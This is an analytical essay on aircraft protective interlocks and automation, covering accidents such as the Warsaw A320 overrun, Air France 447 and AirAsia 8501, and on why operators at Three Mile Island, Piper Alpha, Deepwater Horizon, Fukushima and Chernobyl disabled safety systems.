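The pilot pressed the brakes as soon as the right wheels touched. When nothing happened, he asked the other pilot to help. The reverse levers moved to full, but the reversers stayed shut for another five seconds. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it and caught fire. The training captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

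The crew could have bypassed the wheel-brake condition by turning off the anti-skid system. But they would have had to work out within seconds why the brakes were not working, and without anti-skid the wheels could easily have locked on the wet surface. The spoilers and reversers had no similar switch. The Warsaw commission found that "in emergency, the crew is unable to override the lock-out".

### What caused the overrun?

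The commission named the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause, and added that the aircraft's design and a gap in the operations manual had affected those actions. It had good evidence against the crew, who had turned off the weather radar, did not react to a cockpit display that showed the tailwind, and continued the landing when going around was "justified and still feasible". But the manual was also at fault, because Lufthansa allowed its crews to carry up to 20 extra knots down to the flare, just before touchdown, without telling them how to calculate the extra runway they would need. Airbus allowed 15 and warned against keeping the excess until touchdown.

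Rogers treated Warsaw as a design failure. In his view, an interlock without an override replaces possible pilot error with possible design error, because it assumes the designer has foreseen every situation.

A third analysis came from Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin, who drew a graph of the accident's events and conditions and the causal links between them. According to the University of Bielefeld, where Ladkin worked, the graph brought out fundamental factors that the official report mentions but leaves out of its statement of causes. The embankment and the worn tyres both fit this description. The embankment matters because the commission estimated that the aircraft needed only about another 310 metres to stop, and on clear, level ground it might have done so with far less damage.

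A rough calculation gives each side some support. Between the left wheels' contact and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed at an average of about 1.9 metres per second squared. The table applies this rate to the recorded speeds and changes one factor at a time.

| What changes | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| Pilot's reverse command also releases the spoilers and reversers at once | Leaves the runway at about 49 knots |
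| No tailwind | Stops almost exactly at the end |
| All braking starts when the right wheels touch | Stops about 40 m before the end |
| Wheels touch 420 m earlier, where the landing guidance beam meets the runway | Stops about 60 m before the end |

The actual deceleration varied with the water on the runway, so margins of a few tens of metres mean little. Still, removing any one of the tailwind, the long landing or the delay in the logic might have been enough to prevent the overrun. The dispute is therefore mostly about which of these three factors people should have been expected to prevent.

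An emergency override tied to the pilot's command could have recovered only five of the nine lost seconds, because he did not have the levers at full reverse until four seconds after the first contact. By the same estimate, the aircraft would still have run off the end of the runway, but with less than half the kinetic energy, which could well have saved lives.

### Redesign instead of an override

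The commission recommended that Airbus study emergency use of the spoilers and reversers "independently of meeting the criteria imposed by aircraft logics". It also asked Airbus to consider allowing more reverse power in an emergency, because the engines were limited to 71% of their rated fan speed.

Airbus changed the logic but, as of 1999, had not added a manual override. Rogers reports that the spoilers on the modified A320 extend slightly when only one side senses weight, which presses the aircraft down until both sides do. The reverser logic that the Danish board described after the 2022 incident still required weight on both landing gear legs.

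Older airliners gave the pilot more authority. Rogers notes that if their ground sensors failed to register a landing, the pilot could extend the speed brakes by hand and override the ground lock on reverse thrust. The MD-90's manufacturer at first limited reverse thrust at low speed, partly to protect the engines from debris. After the pilots' union objected that this removed an emergency source of stopping power, for example on an icy ramp, the manufacturer let pilots get full reverse thrust by pulling the lever through a detent. This is much less risky than overriding the ground lock, because it adds power to a reverser that is already open.

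An override of the ground lock might be safer if it worked only within a few feet of the runway. At Warsaw the aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read 2 feet a second before the right wheels touched. An override with this limit could at worst cause a heavy landing, unless the altimeter was wrong, but it would still depend on the pilot noticing the problem and acting. The redesigned spoilers start working as soon as the wheels on one side register weight, without the pilot having to act, so the redesign is probably better than an override for a repeat of Warsaw.

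### A thrust lever that kept the spoilers in

Besides weight on the wheels, an interlock can check the position of the thrust levers. On 17 July 2007, TAM flight 3054, another A320, landed on a wet runway at Congonhas airport in São Paulo with its right reverser out of use. The pilot pulled the left lever into reverse, but the flight data recorder showed the right lever in the climb position. The ground spoilers extend only if neither lever is commanding forward thrust, so they did not deploy. The automatic brakes, which start only after the spoilers do, did not activate either, and the right engine kept pushing the aircraft forwards. It ran off the airport and into a building, killing 199 people, 12 of them on the ground.

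The interlock exists because a lever well forward normally means that the crew want to fly, and spoilers could then make the aircraft sink back onto the runway. How much an override would have helped depends on why the recorder showed the lever where it did, which the Brazilian investigators did not establish. If the pilots had left it there by mistake, they could have met the condition by pulling it back. A separate spoiler switch would have helped only if they had understood the problem, so a clear warning about the lever would have been more useful. If the system had misread the lever's position, a spoiler switch might have been the only way to deploy the spoilers. In both cases the right engine would still have been producing forward thrust, so the switch alone might not have been enough.

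### A reverser that would not close at Copenhagen

On 8 April 2022, a TAP Air Portugal A320 bounced on landing at Copenhagen in gusting wind. The captain had already selected full reverse, but he was uncomfortable with the aircraft's attitude and pushed both thrust levers forward to go around. The right reverser closed and its engine accelerated, but the left reverser stayed open and its engine stayed at idle.

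The left reverser stayed open because of timing. The Danish Accident Investigation Board found that if a lever leaves reverse while the engine's computer has a ground signal, the computer keeps commanding the reverser to close for up to eight seconds, even if the aircraft bounces. If the signal is "air" at that moment, the computer commands the reverser to close only while there is weight on both landing gear legs. Each engine has its own computer and signal chain. When the left wheels briefly lifted, the right engine's computer still had a ground signal but the left engine's did not. Airbus concluded that it could just as easily have been the other way round. The later bounces put weight on the wheels too briefly for the left reverser to close.

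The aircraft drifted left and crossed the edge of the runway with a few feet of clearance. At 1,600 metres past the threshold, it was 11 feet up and 65 metres left of the centreline. The captain needed up to 55% of full right rudder. The symbol that normally shows pilots how much rudder to use after losing an engine was missing, because the display software removed it while a reverser was open and the engine was held at idle. The crew discovered the problem from an alert, shut down the left engine at about 1,200 feet and landed safely with no injuries.

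The engine computer had no manual override. A control for closing the reverser would probably have helped little, since the pilots did not know it was open until they were climbing away. It would also have had to send hydraulic pressure to the reverser in flight, which the valve added after the Lauda Air accident is designed to prevent.

The captain had commanded full thrust on both engines, but the computer held the left one at idle because its reverser was open. Overriding this protection would have been worse, because the left engine would have produced more reverse thrust and pulled the aircraft further towards the side it was already drifting to. The idle protection therefore probably prevented an accident, although the same computer had nearly caused one by stopping the reverser from closing.

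### A rule that pilots break about once a month

Procedures forbade the captain's go-around because a crew must stop once they select reverse thrust. FlightGlobal reports that both pilots knew this, but each was "convinced" that selecting go-around thrust would close the reversers. The captain's experience in 2019 may have strengthened his belief. He had also gone around after selecting reverse then, and both reversers had closed, although one door later came unlatched in flight.

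Other crews have also gone around after selecting reverse. Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop* analysed 3.4 million A320-family flights by 31 operators and found that this happened the equivalent of once a month. Airbus moved the rule against it to a more prominent place in the manual and also planned changes to the aircraft. New engine software, due in 2025 for the most recent version of the affected engine, would close the reversers properly after a rejected landing, and a display update would keep the rudder guidance visible. The Danish board made one recommendation about the engine software and another about EASA's certification rules for large aircraft.

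The rule causes a problem when the landing logic fails to detect that the aircraft is on the ground. A crew in the position of the Warsaw pilots, with the levers in full reverse but the reversers locked shut, would be committed to stopping without two of the means to do it.

Pilots can also break the rule without realising it. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) described an A320 landing at Corfu on 19 June 2024. The co-pilot landed further down the runway than planned and selected reverse as the main wheels touched. The commander took control and applied full power for a go-around before realising that reverse had been selected. Startled, he switched to full reverse, back to full power, then to full reverse again with maximum manual braking. The aircraft stopped about 340 metres before the end of the runway.

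At Corfu, no interlock forced the commander to stop. An interlock that ignored forward thrust commands after reverse was selected would have spared him the indecision and used less runway, but it would also prevent a crew from taking off again to avoid a vehicle in their path. An emergency override would be worth adding to such an interlock. The commander effectively had complete freedom to override, and most of the danger came from his using it twice. He did not know what his colleague had just done with the levers.

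### A go-around switch that did nothing

The crew of Emirates flight 521 also thought they had commanded a go-around. On 3 August 2016, their Boeing 777 touched down far along the runway at Dubai. The captain decided to climb away and pressed the go-around switch. The switch normally makes the automatic throttle advance the thrust levers, but on the 777 it does not work after touchdown. The levers stayed at idle while the crew raised the nose and then the landing gear. The aircraft rose less than 100 feet before it sank back and hit the runway. Everyone on board escaped, but a firefighter died.

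The captain already had an override, since he could push the thrust levers forward by hand at any time. He did so a few seconds before impact, too late for the engines to respond. A switch that worked on the ground would probably have prevented the accident, but an accidental press during a landing could then start an unwanted go-around, like the one that put the Air France 747 in the lagoon at Tahiti. The Dubai crew needed a simpler fix, a clear and immediate signal that the switch had not worked, so that the captain would use the levers while there was still time.

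## What happens when protection is lost and the crew still relies on it?

The go-around switch at Dubai worked in the air but not on the runway. Many protective functions also depend on the state of the aircraft, and a failure can remove them mid-flight. In normal law, an Airbus pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling. Once the angle-of-attack limit is lost, the same input can stall the aircraft, and the stick feels the same.

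### How Airbus control laws step down

When sensors or computers fail, an Airbus replaces normal law with a simpler control law. The table shows the steps on the A330, as the BEA described them in its final report on Air France flight 447.

| Control law | What the stick commands in pitch | What the stick commands in roll | What still limits the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Hard limits on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack |
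| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Load-factor limit, sometimes with weaker protection at high and low speed |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Ailerons and spoilers directly | Load-factor limit, sometimes with weaker protection at high and low speed |
| Direct | Elevators directly | Ailerons and spoilers directly | No hard limits |

In alternate and direct law, a stall warning takes the place of the hard limit on angle of attack.

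The A330's computers revert without the crew's request or approval. They receive airspeed from three independent units and normally use the middle value. If one value strays too far from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree too much, the computers reject both and revert to alternate 2. They also revert if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which suggests that ice has blocked the probes.

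Designers have a good reason to hand authority back to the pilot at this point, because a limit that acts on false data can push a healthy aircraft into a dive, as the Qantas and Lufthansa crews found. The pilot can often manage without the missing data, for example by holding the pitch and thrust that kept the aircraft level a moment earlier. In *Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness*, Ackerman, Seefeldt and colleagues favour final authority for the pilot because designers cannot foresee every situation, which is also Rogers's reason.

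But the handover gives the pilot authority to control the aircraft without making the pilot any more able to do so. The same failure may have blanked the displays, and until then the pilot has usually been watching the autopilot fly. Ackerman and colleagues mention American Eagle flight 4184, which crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, after the automation returned control in icing conditions without showing the pilots how far they could safely manoeuvre.

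The protections also gave the Airbus its speed stability at the edges of the flight envelope. Without them, the pilot doesn't need to pull harder as the aircraft slows, and so lacks a cue that conventional aircraft provide. The BEA noted that in this state, an A330 with too little thrust would eventually stall even if no one touched the stick.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The less experienced one, with 2,936 flying hours, was flying from the right-hand seat. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

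| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Automatic thrust also disconnects, and normal law gives way to alternate law. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 0:11 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law. |
| 0:31 | The left airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing. |
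| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot flying sets full thrust and pulls. |
| About 1:00 | The airspeed displays agree at 185 knots. |
| 1:32 | The other pilot takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops after 54 seconds. |
| 4:23 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. |

The false airspeeds lasted about a minute at most, and only 29 seconds on the left display. The pilot not flying tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another data unit, but this prolonged the fault because the original unit was about to recover.

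The climb did the lasting damage because it slowed the aircraft. In cruise at Mach 0.8, an A330 is only about 1.5° of angle of attack, or 40 knots, from its stall warning. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11° within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At that altitude, an aircraft can climb that fast only by trading speed for height. Even without drag, a climb of 3,000 feet would slow an aircraft from a true airspeed of 461 knots to about 380.

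After the stall warning began, the computers trimmed the stabiliser to match the pilot's stick inputs, moving it from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute. This reinforced the pilot's mistake and made recovery harder, whereas at Nagoya the autopilot had trimmed against the pilot's push.

### A stall warning that stopped when the pilot pulled

The stall warning depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to give a valid reading. The computers therefore discard the sensors' readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false warnings, but it also silenced the warning when the aircraft was deeply stalled, with an angle of attack above 40° and a descent rate of about 10,000 feet per minute.

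When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he reacted by pulling back, and the warning stopped, so the protective function now discouraged the correct input and reinforced the wrong one.

The captain had not seen the climb. He returned just as the continuous warning ended, and then heard it start and stop. The BEA thought that by then only an exceptionally purposeful crew who understood the situation might have regained control.

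### What the crew believed

The pilot not flying read out the change to alternate law, so at least one of the two pilots had seen it. The BEA thought the pilot flying might not have fully taken it in and might have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, in which case the stall warning would have seemed false to him. This would be the clearest example of a pilot relying on a protection he had lost, but he never said anything that confirms it.

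There is better evidence that the pilot feared flying too fast. He reduced thrust shortly before the continuous warning began. About 50 seconds into it he said, "I have the impression we have speed", and moved the thrust levers to idle. He then tried to extend the speed brakes. He may have taken the noise of the air and the shaking of the wing as signs of excessive speed, and a message had given a maximum speed but no minimum. A pilot who believed he was flying too fast would pull up whether or not he thought the stall protection was working.

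The flight director may also have misled him. It draws bars on the main display to guide the pilot along a path, and the bars disappeared and came back by themselves. Just before the continuous stall warning, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) notes that the flight recorder did not capture the bars, so investigators had to reconstruct them. The recorder did not capture the right-hand airspeed display either, so nobody knows exactly what the pilot flying saw. The BEA concluded only that the bars probably influenced him, which is more cautious than AIN's headline.

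### Training, startle, handling or feedback?

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's statement of causes, which lists the inconsistent airspeeds first and then "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Investigators and commentators have explained those inputs in several ways.

Training explains part of the crew's response. Both co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they expected the warning. Their exercise with unreliable airspeed had not included the many messages they met over the Atlantic. The pilot flying may also have remembered a drill for a stall warning after take-off, which calls for full thrust and a pitch of about 12.5°, far too high for 35,000 feet.

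The BEA also blamed startle, and FlightGlobal quotes its view that "emotional shock" at the disconnection helps explain the excessive inputs. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the first pull as inadvertent, made while the pilot was struggling with the stick in turbulence. The control law could have contributed to the pull. In alternate 2 the pilot had to correct every roll by direct control, while the computers still held the flight path in pitch, so he needed to do a lot in roll and almost nothing in pitch.

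A third explanation is poor feedback. The crew received no message that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have masked it. Neither pilot could easily see the other's stick, and the cockpit had no direct display of angle of attack. Ackerman and colleagues attribute the accident to the automation's failure to disclose the inconsistent sensors, but their explanation leaves out much of what the BEA found.

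In the similar events that the BEA studied, almost every crew that heard the stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none performed the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, yet their aircraft did not depart significantly from their flight paths. Gaps in training and feedback explain why a crew might misread the situation, but other crews misread it and survived. Startle and poor handling better explain why this pilot climbed. Feedback still mattered a great deal once the climb had begun, because it gave the crew little help in noticing and undoing the mistake.

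Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA recommended better initial and recurrent training, clearer instrument messages and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

A lower French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. According to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the Paris Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2026 and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". Both said they would appeal, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*. The ruling on criminal liability does not settle why the pilot pulled back on the stick.

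### A reset in flight on AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, an AirAsia A320 was flying from Surabaya to Singapore with 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint in the unit that limits rudder travel kept triggering the same caution. Indonesian investigators found that the crew followed the published procedure for the first three cautions. After the fourth, the flight data changed in a way consistent with someone pulling the circuit breakers for both flight augmentation computers, which manage the rudder. The captain had seen an engineer do this on the ground three days earlier.

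A reset that was harmless on the ground disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust in flight and switched the flight controls from normal law to alternate law. The rudder moved slightly and the aircraft began to roll left. Nobody touched the controls for nine seconds, by which time the bank had reached 54°. The co-pilot, who was flying, then pulled back. The aircraft climbed from 32,000 to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

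During the descent the captain pushed his stick forward while the co-pilot kept pulling. Airbus computers add the two inputs unless one pilot uses a button that gives his stick priority, so the pilots' commands largely cancelled each other out. The captain had the authority to take over but did not use it effectively.

The breakers left no record, so the reset is a strong inference from the pattern in the data. The data also cannot show what either pilot expected to lose. The crew apparently wanted to clear a nuisance caution, unlike operators who switch off a protective function because they don't want it to act. The co-pilot may have been relying on the stall protection, or he may have pulled back in alarm.

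The crew of AirAsia 8501 had valid airspeeds throughout and still held the aircraft in a stall, so an accident like Air France 447 can happen without missing airspeed data. On both flights, manual control returned abruptly at high altitude, and a sustained pull on the sidestick followed. The Indonesian investigators also found that the AirAsia pilots had no upset recovery training on the A320. Airbus's training manual at the time considered it unnecessary on aircraft with these protections. The reliance on protection therefore began before the flight, because the airline had not trained the crew in a skill they would need only if the protections failed.

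### Protections that are absent by design

Some protective functions switch off in certain states even when every sensor and computer works.

On 26 June 1988, an Air France A320 with 136 people on board made a low pass at an air show at Habsheim, near Mulhouse. It flew into trees beyond the runway, and three people died. Alpha floor, the function that added thrust at Nagoya, is disabled below 100 feet during an approach. Otherwise, it could add full thrust during a landing, when the nose is high and the pilot wants to slow down.

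The crew at Habsheim were not relying on alpha floor, because the captain had planned to disable it, fly past at 100 feet with the nose high, and have the co-pilot add thrust by hand. The recorders showed that the aircraft was at about 30 feet with its engines at idle, and that the crew selected full thrust only seconds before it hit the trees. The French inquiry commission attributed the accident to the low height, the low and falling speed, the idling engines and the late use of thrust.

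The captain later said that he had believed he was higher and that the engines had been slow to respond, but the commission found that the engines had performed as certified. He also disputed the authenticity of the recorder data, a claim that the French courts rejected. He relied on the angle-of-attack limit, which worked and kept the aircraft from stalling. But such a limit cannot provide thrust or clear an obstacle, and his confidence in it may have encouraged him to fly with so little margin.

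The crew of Asiana flight 214, the Boeing 777 that hit the seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, expected help from the automatic throttle. The pilot flying was too high on the approach and selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a hold state, in which it stayed engaged but no longer moved the levers, so the pilot could set thrust by hand.

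In this state the throttle also lacks its usual low-speed protection. Airspeed fell from a target of 137 knots to a minimum of about 103. The crew began a go-around below 100 feet, too late to avoid the seawall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot told the NTSB that he had expected the automatic throttle to maintain the speed. His interview is good evidence of what he believed, and there are no such interviews for Air France 447 or AirAsia 8501 because nobody survived. But he gave it after the accident and had a reason to explain himself. The NTSB cited the complexity of the automation and shortcomings in training, but also the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed. Their airspeed displays worked, and any of the three pilots in the cockpit could have pushed the throttle levers forward.

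Boeing could have kept the low-speed protection working in the hold state. When a test pilot objected to the same gap during certification of the later 787, Boeing added a note to the manual. This is a weak remedy because a pilot who already thinks the aircraft will protect him has to remember a rare exception to a protection that works almost all the time. Changing the logic also has a drawback, since the throttle might then add thrust when a pilot had deliberately set the levers at idle.

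### The Heathrow event of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a British Airways A320 arriving from Düsseldorf received two stall warnings while approaching London Heathrow. According to BEA's notice *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways on 06/07/26*, which passes on preliminary information from the UK, a failed air data unit triggered the first warning. The crew flew in alternate law and made an urgency call. The second warning came at 3,000 feet, followed by a "possible aggressive recovery", and the crew upgraded the call to a mayday.

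IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* adds that the crew abandoned the first approach and held while they worked through checklists. After the second warning, the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet before the crew stabilised the approach, and it landed without injuries or damage. Aero Corner's *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* (2026) reports that the AAIB classified the event as a serious incident. Another British Airways A320 had an upset at Heathrow three days later, but BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 operated by British Airways on 09/07/26* attributes that upset to turbulence.

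The AAIB has not said that the aircraft stalled or that a pilot made an error. Press reports of a stall at about 4,000 feet and a blunder by the first officer came from an unnamed source. The published accounts also don't explain why the air data unit failed, or why the failure took the aircraft out of normal law. On the A330, at least, the computers can outvote a single bad airspeed source.

Most importantly, nobody has established whether the stall warnings were correct. If they were, the recovery may have prevented an accident, and descending about 800 feet was reasonable. If the failed unit caused both warnings, the crew made an abrupt manoeuvre close to the ground for no benefit. The crew evidently knew that they were in alternate law, so on present evidence they were not relying on a lost protection. The event instead illustrates that pilots have to take stall warnings seriously once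 the hard limit has gone, even though the fault that removed the limit can also produce false warnings.

### Showing pilots their remaining limits

Ackerman and colleagues, from the University of Illinois and NASA, designed a display to show pilots how much of the flight envelope remains, so that they do not have to work it out from the name of a control law. It adds coloured bars to the pilot's main screen to mark the limits on airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip, pitch, bank and load factor. The limits move as conditions change. The display also shows them in terms of the pilot's control inputs, so the pilot can see how much of each input the protection will allow.

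The protection behind the display can override the pilot, but designers can also set it to only suggest commands. Ackerman and colleagues described a planned test with pilots but reported no results. They acknowledged that the position of two of the new indicators conflicted with an FAA rule on instrument layout.

Another NASA group, at the Ames Research Center, did test showing estimated limits on a primary flight display, with airline crews flying difficult approaches in a full-motion simulator. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues concluded that the display could significantly improve crews' situational awareness. But better awareness does not necessarily produce a better recovery. In the Delft experiment with the stiffening sidestick, which included alternate law, pilots preferred the added feedback but did not fly significantly better with it.

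Such a display would also need data that the computers still accept. On an A330, the marker for the stall warning speed disappears when the computers reject the airspeeds, just when the crew most need it. A display of angle of attack might still have helped the crew of Air France 447, because those sensors do not depend on the pitot probes. But the designers would have had to stop the computers from discarding the angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, or the display would have gone blank in the stall along with the warning.

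A convincing test would remove the protection at high altitude without warning the pilots, and measure whether those with the display stop pulling sooner than those without it. It would also have to disable the display in some runs, because pilots who learn to depend on it could lose its benefit when it fails. Delft's pilots lost their advantage as soon as the researchers removed the guiding force.

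## Why do operators switch off protective systems?

Pilots can lose protective functions because a sensor or computer fails, but operators also switch them off. The AirAsia crew probably did so unintentionally when they pulled circuit breakers to clear a caution. In the seven cases below, people blocked, throttled or bypassed a protective function because they did not want it to act, at least for the time being.

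| Case | What the function did | How people took it out of action | What they wanted | Could anyone see it was off? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staines, 1972 | Pushed an airliner's nose down near a stall | Pilots pulled a lever | Unknown | Yes, from the lever | Stall and crash, 118 deaths |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Pumped water into the reactor | Operators cut the flow | To avoid overfilling | Yes, but not that the core was uncovered | Severe core damage |
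| Chernobyl, 1986 | Cooled the core, and shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped | Staff locked valves and blocked the signal | To complete a test | Yes, the staff had planned it | Explosion, largely for other reasons |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Started the fire pumps | Staff set the pumps to manual | To protect divers | Yes, it was a known practice | Fire spread, 167 deaths |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Sounded an alarm across the rig | Staff set it to "inhibited" | To let people sleep | Yes, a technician complained | Explosion, 11 deaths |
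| Fukushima unit 1, 2011 | Cooled the reactor without pumps | Operators closed a valve | To limit the rate of cooling | Not after the power failed | Core meltdown |
| Wootton Bassett, 2015 | Braked a train after a missed warning or near a red signal | A fireman opened a valve in the cab | To avoid stopping | No, the displays looked normal | Train ran past a red signal, no injuries |

The operators switched off protective systems because they misdiagnosed the situation, wanted to end a nuisance, had a conflicting goal, or followed a routine that everyone tolerated. Several cases involved more than one of these reasons.

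### Misdiagnosis

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose water. Emergency pumps started automatically. The President's Commission on the accident found that the operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to steady the pressure. They had learned in training not to let it fill with water, or "go solid", because without the cushion a small disturbance can raise the pressure sharply.

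In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve at the top of the pressuriser stuck open, so the water level there rose while the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core. They took a full pressuriser to mean a full reactor, so they throttled the emergency cooling pumps. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not throttled the pumps.

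The Commission also criticised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for concentrating on large pipe breaks. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that "operator error" is the wrong label, because training and poor procedures told the operators to respond to these symptoms as they did. It agrees that throttling the pumps turned a minor event into a major one. If this is right, stricter discipline would not have helped, because a well-disciplined operator would have done the same.

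The crew in the Staines accident had seconds to interpret what was happening. On 18 June 1972, a British European Airways Trident had just left Heathrow when someone retracted its droops about 60 knots below the proper speed. Droops are movable leading edges that let the wing fly slowly. The control column shook as a warning, and the stall recovery system pushed it forward. The inquiry found that the crew did not work out why the column was shaking and then "dumped" the recovery system (findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). Photographs at The National Archives show the system's inhibit lever in the pulled position in the wreckage.

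The aircraft had no cockpit voice recorder, so any account of the crew's motive is a guess. If they thought the droops were still out, they would have had reason to believe the push was false. The lever let them act on that belief at once, but it disabled the one system that was responding correctly.

### Nuisance

Michael Williams, the chief electronics technician on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, told investigators in July 2010, three months after the explosion of 20 April, that he had found the rig's general alarm "inhibited" about a year earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he learned that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. The control panel would still show a problem, but the alarm would not sound throughout the rig unless somebody decided to sound it. Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system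 on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill* reports that the alarm did not go off in the emergency and that workers had to warn the crew by loudspeaker.

Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed this account. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* notes that the company produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms. Transocean also cited an April inspection that had found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced. The inspection does not contradict Williams, because he described a break between the panel and the rig-wide alarm, which could have existed even if every detector was working. The crew statements are harder to reconcile with his testimony, unless those crew members had heard local alarms.

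Fires and gas leaks are rare, so most alarms will be false even with good detectors, as the invented figures in the opening section showed. The managers' complaint was therefore probably genuine, but they could have reduced the false alarms at the detectors or woken only the people needed to check them. Williams knew that the function was off and objected repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion. His supervisors told him that they had orders to leave it off, so he had the information but no change authority.

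### Conflicting goals

A protective system can also endanger something else operators must protect. The fire pumps on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea drew in seawater, and the suction could kill a diver near the intake, so staff switched the diesel pumps to manual during diving. On 6 July 1988 an explosion started a fire while the pumps were on manual. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that someone then had to start each pump with a switch beside it. Workers abandoned the control room within minutes.

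Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen's public inquiry found this practice was peculiar to Piper Alpha and had continued despite a recommendation to change it. Other platforms evidently managed the conflict differently. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* lists the case as an example of putting personal safety ahead of process safety. The danger to a diver was easy to picture, while the danger to everyone else depended on a fire that might never happen. It is uncertain how much the pumps would have helped, since the explosion may also have damaged the pipes they fed.

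At Fukushima Daiichi, cooling the reactor conflicted with protecting its steel. Unit 1 had isolation condensers, which condense steam from the reactor in pipes that run through a tank of water, then return the condensed water to the reactor by gravity. They started automatically at 14:52 on 11 March 2011, soon after the earthquake. Operators stopped them by hand at about 15:03 so that the reactor would not cool faster than 55°C an hour, according to a timeline from the International Atomic Energy Agency. By then the reactor pressure had fallen to about 4 megapascals. If it started near 7, the water's boiling point had dropped from about 286°C to 250°C in 11 minutes, more than three times the permitted rate.

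The operators then cycled one condenser on and off to hold the pressure steady, a sensible way to run it. It happened to be off when the tsunami cut the power at about 15:37. The panels went dark, and the operators could no longer see which valves were open. According to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, the plant's rules made the shift supervisors responsible for decisions in an accident, but the supervisors had lost the information they needed to make them.

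When some indicators came back that evening, the operators opened the valves, saw steam for a short time, and closed one of the valves at 18:25. TEPCO, the plant's owner, later found the condenser's tank 65% full, compared with the normal 80%, and concluded that the condenser could have kept cooling if the operators had left the valve open. Analysts at the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization calculated that a restart within an hour of the tsunami would have prevented the meltdown, according to a newspaper report that TEPCO (2011) discussed. But the steam had died away while the valves were open, and TEPCO had to investigate why, so a restarted condenser might not have worked at full strength. The government believed until May that the condenser had been working normally, according to The Japan Times' *Reactor worker error comes to light* (2011).

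### Chernobyl and the change of verdict

Chernobyl was long the standard example of operators who caused a disaster by switching off safety systems. The staff were testing whether a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators were ready. Earlier tests had failed. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), staff removed the fuses of the emergency cooling pumps and padlocked the valves for this test, apparently because they feared that cold water would shock the hot core. They also blocked the signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped. A Soviet official quoted in Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe* called this a violation of the "most sacred rule".

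Valery Legasov, who presented the Soviet account in Vienna in August 1986, said the operators felt extreme pressure to finish that night because the next chance was a year away. He also said the designers made a psychological mistake by not foreseeing that operators might deliberately switch off protections.

In IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), usually known as INSAG-7, the agency's advisory group stood by its general conclusions about the causes but accepted that most of the accusations that operators broke rules were wrong or less relevant than it had thought. In the revised account, disabling the emergency cooling and changing the protection settings had not contributed to the original cause, and the design of the reactor mattered more. The reactor's power tended to rise when cooling water turned to steam, and the shutdown rods briefly added power at the bottom of the core when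 they entered from the fully withdrawn position.

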